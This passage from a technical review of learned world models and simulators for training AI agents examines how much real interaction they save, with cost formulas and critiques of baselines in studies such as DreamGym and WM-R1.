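The average ratio improved mainly because of GPT-4o-mini. This model rarely succeeds, so a few more successful replays change its ratio a lot. Overall, replays succeeded hardly more often than before.

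The mixture also changed the kind of error the simulator made. It had often failed to recognise solutions that worked when it used GPT-4o's recordings alone, but with the mixture, at least a fifth of the successes it reported failed when replayed. Recordings from more agents make a simulator useful to a wider range of policies, but its rewards still need to be checked against the real environment.

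### Moving the state into code or a database

A program for the mug game would need only a few variables, such as the mug's location, whether it is clean, and whether the valve is open. It would keep track of a closed valve throughout a long game, and it could check directly whether a clean mug was on the table. These are the reasons for replacing a text simulator with code, as in WorldCoder.

Code can simulate an environment very well when the rules are clear. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025) tested programs written by language models for backgammon, connect four, tic-tac-toe, and generalised versions of tic-tac-toe and chess. The programs predicted at least 99.9% of test transitions correctly. Writing and correcting a program took an average of 2 to 17 calls to a language model, whereas an LLM simulator needs a call for every step of every game.

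Writing a working environment from a looser description is much harder. *Agent2World* (2025) reports results on ByteSized32, a benchmark in which language models write text games about science and everyday knowledge. When GPT-4.1-mini wrote the games without an example, about 94% contained the required objects and actions, but only 6% could be won. With one example, 14% could be won. A newer model would probably do better, but these results show that code can run and contain all the right parts while the rules connecting them are wrong.

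Code written by a language model can contain the same false assumptions as text written by one. If the model has no information about the valve, it will write a program in which the tap always works, and a policy trained on that program will learn to rely on the tap. With code, however, a developer can find the faulty line and correct it for every future rollout.

Most of the state of software tools can be stored in a database. Li and colleagues' survey describes Agent World Model (a separate project from *Agentic World Modeling*), which has over 1,000 environments. Each environment has its own database, and every tool call becomes a query whose effects a program can check. Training in these environments improved agents' tool use, including on tests unlike the training tasks.

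*Agent-World* (2026), from Renmin University of China and ByteDance, goes further and fills its databases with information from the web. It has 1,978 environments and 19,822 tools. *Agent-World* argues that language-model simulators tend to hallucinate and often behave differently from real systems. But executable tools can be wrong too. *Agent-World* keeps a tool if it passes more than half of its tests, so a tool that fails four out of ten can remain in an environment.

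The main objection to code is that many environments are too open-ended to program completely. Li and colleagues recommend code for fixed rules, such as those of games and software tools, and language models where the results depend on common sense or the variety of the web. For example, a database can store a customer's orders, but it can't determine how the customer will respond to an unexpected offer.

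Simulators can also combine code with a language model. WALL-E uses code for the rules the language model gets wrong, and Qwen-AgentWorld keeps the facts of its invented worlds in a database while a language model writes the web pages. It is hard to decide what should happen when the text introduces something new. If a player uses a mug to hit the pipe under a sink, the language model can describe the pipe starting to leak. But unless the program has a variable for the leak, the floor may be dry again when the player returns.

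## How much real interaction is saved

Grounding a simulator usually takes real data, such as recordings, lookups or real rewards. Whether the simulator still saves interaction depends on how much of this data it needs and how many agents share it. A full account covers five things:

- the real steps that the policy takes during training
- the real data that went into building the simulator
- the real steps kept for correcting the simulator or finishing the agent's training
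- the computation for building and running the simulator
- help from stronger models, which may write explanations, generate trajectories or judge attempts

### When a simulator pays for itself

Suppose an agent needs N real steps without a simulator, and each one costs c. Building a simulator takes D real steps plus a further cost B, for fine-tuning and for any work by a stronger model. Each agent then takes M simulated steps at a cost of s each, and A real steps for correction. Training K agents costs

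KNc without the simulator, and Dc + B + K(Ms + Ac) with it.

The simulator is therefore cheaper once

K > (Dc + B) / (Nc − Ms − Ac)

as long as the bottom of the fraction is positive.

In this invented example, a real step costs 2 cents and a simulated one costs half a cent. An agent needs 80,000 real steps without a simulator, or 80,000 simulated and 5,000 real steps with one. Building the simulator takes 100,000 real steps and $400 in other costs.

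| | One agent | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Real steps without the simulator | 80,000 | 800,000 |
| Real steps with it | 105,000 | 150,000 |
| Cost without the simulator | $1,600 | $16,000 |
| Cost with it | $2,900 | $7,400 |

For one agent, the simulator adds real steps and cost. For ten, it saves 81% of the real steps and 54% of the cost. It starts to save real steps with the second agent (100,000 upfront / 75,000 saved per agent = 1.3) and money with the third ($2,400 upfront / $1,100 saved per agent = 2.2).

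If a real step cost only 0.4 cents, training an agent would cost $320 without the simulator and $420 with it, not counting the cost of building the simulator. The simulator would still save real steps if enough agents shared it, but it would not save money however many did.

The formula assumes that the simulator works equally well for every agent, which is optimistic because a simulator built from one agent's recordings can be much less reliable for another. On the other hand, a developer may need to collect almost none of D if someone has already published suitable recordings. Such recordings are common for benchmarks but much less likely to exist for a company's internal software.

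### DreamGym's main results

Chen and colleagues compared agents trained in DreamGym with those trained in the real environments. The table shows success rates for Llama-3.1-8B. The second column gives the number of real transitions the paper lists for each method.

| Training | Real transitions listed | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (SFT) | 20,000 | 35.1% | 68.0% | 5.5% |
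| GRPO in the real environment | 80,000 | 65.0% | 70.9% | 6.1% |
| GRPO in the simulator | 0 | 63.9% | 66.3% | 9.1% |
| GRPO in the simulator, then in the real environment | 5,000 | 75.0% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

On WebShop, simulated training nearly matched training on 80,000 real transitions, and training on 5,000 real transitions afterwards raised success by 11 points. The average over the paper's six agents, which combine three language models with two algorithms (GRPO and PPO), shows the same pattern: 64.2% success with real training, 62.5% with simulated training and 70.2% with both.

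On ALFWorld, all six agents trained only in simulation scored 2.1 to 8.8 points lower than their counterparts with real training. The three trained with GRPO in the simulator averaged 66.5%, slightly below the 67.2% that the same models reached by imitating 20,000 real transitions. On WebShop, however, GRPO in the simulator achieved nearly twice the success rate of imitation.

Adding 5,000 real transitions to simulated training raised the ALFWorld average to 70.9%, compared with 69.5% for real training alone. Chen and colleagues write that this combination consistently beats training from scratch in the real environment. It did better in nine of the twelve comparisons on WebShop and ALFWorld and was at most 1.2 points behind in the other three.

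### The real data behind the zero

The zero in the table covers only the policy's own steps. It excludes the recordings that Chen and colleagues used to train the simulator, described in an appendix. For WebShop, they combined 1,600 human demonstrations with 2,000 trajectories from an expert agent and random exploration. For ALFWorld, they used 3,200 expert demonstrations and 2,000 other trajectories. Most of the WebArena data came from successful attempts by the best agents on a public leaderboard.

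Chen and colleagues note that a trajectory often has about ten steps, which gives a rough size for each dataset:

| Environment | Recorded trajectories | Approximate transitions | Transitions per agent if six share the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 3,600 | 36,000 | 6,000 |
| ALFWorld | 5,200 | 52,000 | 8,700 |
| WebArena | 4,800 | 48,000 | 8,000 |

A single WebShop agent therefore needs about 36,000 real transitions instead of 80,000, a saving of 55%. The extra 5,000 real steps bring the total to 41,000, about half of the original 80,000. According to the paper's introduction, the combined method uses less than 10% of the usual amount of real data, but this is true only if the recordings are not counted. If six agents share the simulator and each takes 5,000 real steps, the average is 11,000 per agent, a saving of 86%.

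Even these figures are uncertain, because the real-environment agents received 80,000 transitions but may have needed fewer. If one of them had already reached 64% after 50,000 transitions, the saving for a single agent would be 28%.

A smaller simulator dataset could increase the saving, since DreamGym still worked fairly well on WebShop with only 10,000 transitions.

### "Over 30%" on WebArena

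According to the abstract, DreamGym outperforms all baselines on WebArena by over 30%. The results section gives the figure as "success rates exceeding 30% across all backbones", which contradicts the paper's table, where agents trained only in the simulator have success rates of 9.1% to 14.5%.

The abstract's claim is correct as a relative improvement. The smallest gain over the best baseline for the same language model is 37%, from 7.3% to 10.0% of tasks solved. But the test has only 165 tasks, so the number solved rose from about 12 to 16 or 17. For Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO, the agent solved 15 tasks after simulated training and 10 after real training.

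The real-environment baseline was also weak. Chen and colleagues could run only four WebArena servers, which allowed four attempts at a time. They also kept attempts in the training data that had failed to execute properly or that WebArena's scoring program had misjudged. In DynaWeb's comparison, WebRL, which learns from online websites, reached 26.7% on WebArena. DynaWeb's set-up was different, but this result suggests that a better real-environment baseline was possible, even though Chen and colleagues describe DreamGym as the only viable way to train agents on WebArena with reinforcement learning.

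DreamGym's WebArena results are therefore good evidence that a simulator can help a team that can't run many copies of an environment, but they show little about how simulated training compares with well-run real training.

### A thousand simulated trajectories

Li and colleagues found in *From Word to World* that fine-tuning an agent on 1,000 successful simulated trajectories worked about as well as using 1,000 real ones, in both SciWorld and WebShop. The same agent produced both sets of trajectories, so a difference in playing skill can't explain the results. A simulated trajectory counted as successful if the simulator predicted that the agent had succeeded.

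Li and colleagues also mixed real and simulated trajectories. In SciWorld, a set with 1,000 of each did better than either kind alone, but it was also twice as large as the set of either kind. Comparing the mixed set with 2,000 real trajectories would show how much a simulated trajectory adds when real ones are already available.

The simulators learned from 40,000 real trajectories in SciWorld and 70,000 in WebShop, all recorded with GPT-4o as the agent. GPT-4o succeeds in about 35% of SciWorld tasks and 29% of WebShop tasks. If its success rate was similar during recording, the data already contained about 14,000 successful trajectories in SciWorld and 20,000 in WebShop. A developer who wanted 1,000 good examples could pick them from these recordings.

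The simulator saves real interaction only if it is used heavily. If half of an agent's real attempts succeed, collecting 1,000 successes takes 2,000 attempts. The SciWorld simulator therefore offsets the 40,000 trajectories it was trained on after producing 20 such sets, and the WebShop simulator offsets its 70,000 after 35. Accuracy in SciWorld levelled off at about 20,000 trajectories, so a simulator trained on that many might have offset them after ten sets.

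Reinforcement learning uses up attempts much faster than imitation. With Li and colleagues' GRPO settings, each update uses eight attempts at each of 16 tasks, or 128 attempts. At this rate, 40,000 trajectories last for about 310 updates, so a simulator that could replace the environment for several long training runs would soon save more real attempts than were needed for its training data. Li and colleagues did not test this, because their reinforcement learning took place in the real environments.

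### Learning the dynamics before reinforcement learning

In their other training experiment, Li and colleagues used the recordings to prepare the agent itself. They first fine-tuned it to predict the environment's responses in 1,000 trajectories, then to imitate GPT-4o's actions, also with 1,000 trajectories. Finally, they trained it with GRPO. The baseline skipped the prediction stage.

The agents that first learned the dynamics reached higher final success rates in both ALFWorld and SciWorld. Li and colleagues suggest that this stage corrects false assumptions that would otherwise cause failures. In the mug game, for example, an agent that had learned to predict a dry tap would waste fewer attempts to wash the mug.

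However, a higher final success rate does not show that the prediction stage saves interaction. Its 1,000 trajectories contain as many attempts as about eight GRPO updates. If they had to be newly collected, the stage would save interaction only if the agent then reached the baseline's success rate more than about eight updates sooner. The baseline also had less training overall, so a fairer baseline would have the same total number of updates, with the extra ones spent on imitation.

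A method that uses few demonstrations can still require a large amount of interaction. In *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026), the agent imitates only 32 trajectories, containing 429 actions in ALFWorld and 158 in WebShop. But before this, it trains on 76,156 transitions in ALFWorld and 19,884 in WebShop, more than a hundred times as many steps in each case.

### Savings in samples, time and money

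A method can use fewer real samples but take more time. IRIS, for example, learned each Atari game from two hours of play but needed about a week of computation. When the environment is slow, using fewer real samples can also save time. WMRL cut GPU-hours by about two thirds by predicting the results of most programs instead of running them.

*World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026), a position paper, argues for using simulators when real interaction is expensive or risky. Agents would train mostly in the simulator, with occasional real interaction to collect data and check results. The paper also points out that simulated steps can run in parallel, while many real ones have to happen in sequence. Running steps in parallel saves time, but each step still takes computation.

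DreamGym's time savings come partly from this difference. Chen and colleagues report that training for WebArena with DreamGym took between a fifth and a third of the time and GPU-hours needed to train on the real websites. But the real websites ran on only four servers, so the GPUs may have been idle much of the time. More servers would have shortened real training without changing how many transitions it needed.

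*WM-R1* (2026) includes a more informative comparison, for agents that operate Android phones. All three methods below ran on the same hardware.

| Method | Experience during training | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| MobileGUI-RL | Live Android environment | 36.5 |
| WM-R1 | World model | 11.2 |
| UI-R1 | Recorded trajectories only | 7.8 |

Training in the world model took 69% fewer GPU-hours than training in the live environment, but training directly on recordings, without either, was even faster. The extra 3.4 hours for WM-R1 are worthwhile only if they produce a better agent than the recordings alone, so comparing WM-R1 with the live environment is not enough to justify them.

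The choice of baseline matters just as much in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026). Its system, TRUSTEE, uses an 8-billion-parameter language model to simulate the tools that an agent calls. TRUSTEE trained three agents in 30 to 43 hours each. EnvScaler, which uses programmed environments, took 140 to 170 hours to train the same agents, but Tool-N1, another training method, took only 20 to 27.

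TRUSTEE reserves four of its eight GPUs for the simulator, and these are idle while the agent's weights are updated. TRUSTEE therefore reports no hidden overhead. This is fair when comparing total time on eight GPUs, but anyone renting the GPUs pays for the idle ones too. Simia instead pays for a response from a commercial model after every simulated action.

Simulation can have aims other than saving resources. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team values its simulator because it can create rare failures and environments that would be difficult to set up for real, and states that its reason for simulating environments is "not for cost reduction". Such a simulator should be compared with the resources needed to create the same situations by other means.

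### Other explanations for the gains

DreamGym's simulator learned from explanations written by a stronger language model and, for WebArena, from recordings of some of the best available agents. An agent trained in the simulator may therefore benefit from knowledge that the baseline agent, trained in the real environment, never received. One way to test this is to give the baseline the same explanations and recordings before its real training. Another is to build the simulator from the agent's own base model, as Yang and colleagues did in WMRL.

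Even without a stronger teacher, a simulator's training data might be enough to improve an agent directly. A control for this would train the agent on exactly the same recordings without a simulator. *SAPD* (2026) illustrates this kind of training, using 2,382 expert trajectories for ALFWorld and 909 successful ones for WebShop, with no environment interaction. DreamGym's imitation baseline is only a partial control because it uses 20,000 transitions, while the simulator was trained on 36,000 to 52,000.

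**New tasks.** DreamGym also generates tasks of suitable difficulty, while its real-environment baseline trains only on the original ones. Without the generated tasks, DreamGym's success rate was 57.3% on WebShop, compared with 65.0% for real training, and 7.3% on WebArena. The WebArena agent was probably Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO, which also reached 7.3% with real training. DreamGym's advantage on WebArena may therefore come entirely from the generated tasks.

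To separate the two effects, both agents should practise the same tasks in the same order. This is easy with the original tasks, but someone would first have to check that each generated task is possible in the real environment, for instance that the shop sells the requested sofa.

A simulator looks better when the baseline is a real-environment agent weakened by too few servers, poor settings or an algorithm that wastes data. LWM-DPO's 11.3-fold improvement is an example.

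*DRILL* (2026) deals with this problem more carefully. Its agents learn from a conventional simulator, which stands in for the real environment, and from a learned world model that takes less compute to run. In each training round, DRILL and the baseline both get 30 episodes from the conventional simulator. The baseline also keeps the latest 600 episodes and learns from them repeatedly.

This makes the comparison fair in terms of samples but not computation, since DRILL also has to generate imagined rollouts and calculate more complicated gradients. *DRILL* states that it does not count this extra computation. A complete evaluation would add a second baseline with the same total computing time.

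### What the main studies saved

Li and colleagues' survey lists whether each method needs the real environment during training. It gives "no" for DreamGym and Simia and "partial" for DynaWeb and WebEvolver. These ratings are useful to a developer who has no live access, but they don't measure how much real data a method uses. DynaWeb's real trajectories are recordings, like those used to build DreamGym's simulator, while WebEvolver's agent visits live websites.

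| Method | What it saved | What the saving leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| DreamGym on WebShop | 80,000 real policy steps per agent, at nearly the same success rate | About 36,000 recorded transitions, a stronger model's explanations, and generated tasks |
| Simulated trajectories in *From Word to World* | 1,000 successful real trajectories | 40,000 to 70,000 real trajectories for the simulator |
| Dynamics training in *From Word to World* | No measured saving in steps, but higher final success | 1,000 recorded trajectories and an additional stage of training |
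| Simia-RL on OfficeBench | All real steps during reinforcement learning | Recorded seeds, and the cost and knowledge of the commercial models |
| DynaWeb | Live web access while training the policy | Recordings for the simulator, and expert trajectories in half of the policy's training |
| WebEvolver | Further live attempts at tasks the agent had failed | Earlier rounds of practice on 1,516 real web tasks |
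| Qwen-AgentWorld | Live searches and tool calls while training agents | More than 10 million trajectories for the simulator |
| WM-R1 | 25.3 of 36.5 GPU-hours, compared with a live Android environment | The cost of building the world model |
| LWM-DPO | An unknown number of steps; 91.2% success against 8.1% after 10,000 steps | How many steps the baseline needs to catch up, and the language model's computation |
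| WMRL | About two thirds of total GPU-hours | Little, since the total includes both the predictions and the remaining real runs |
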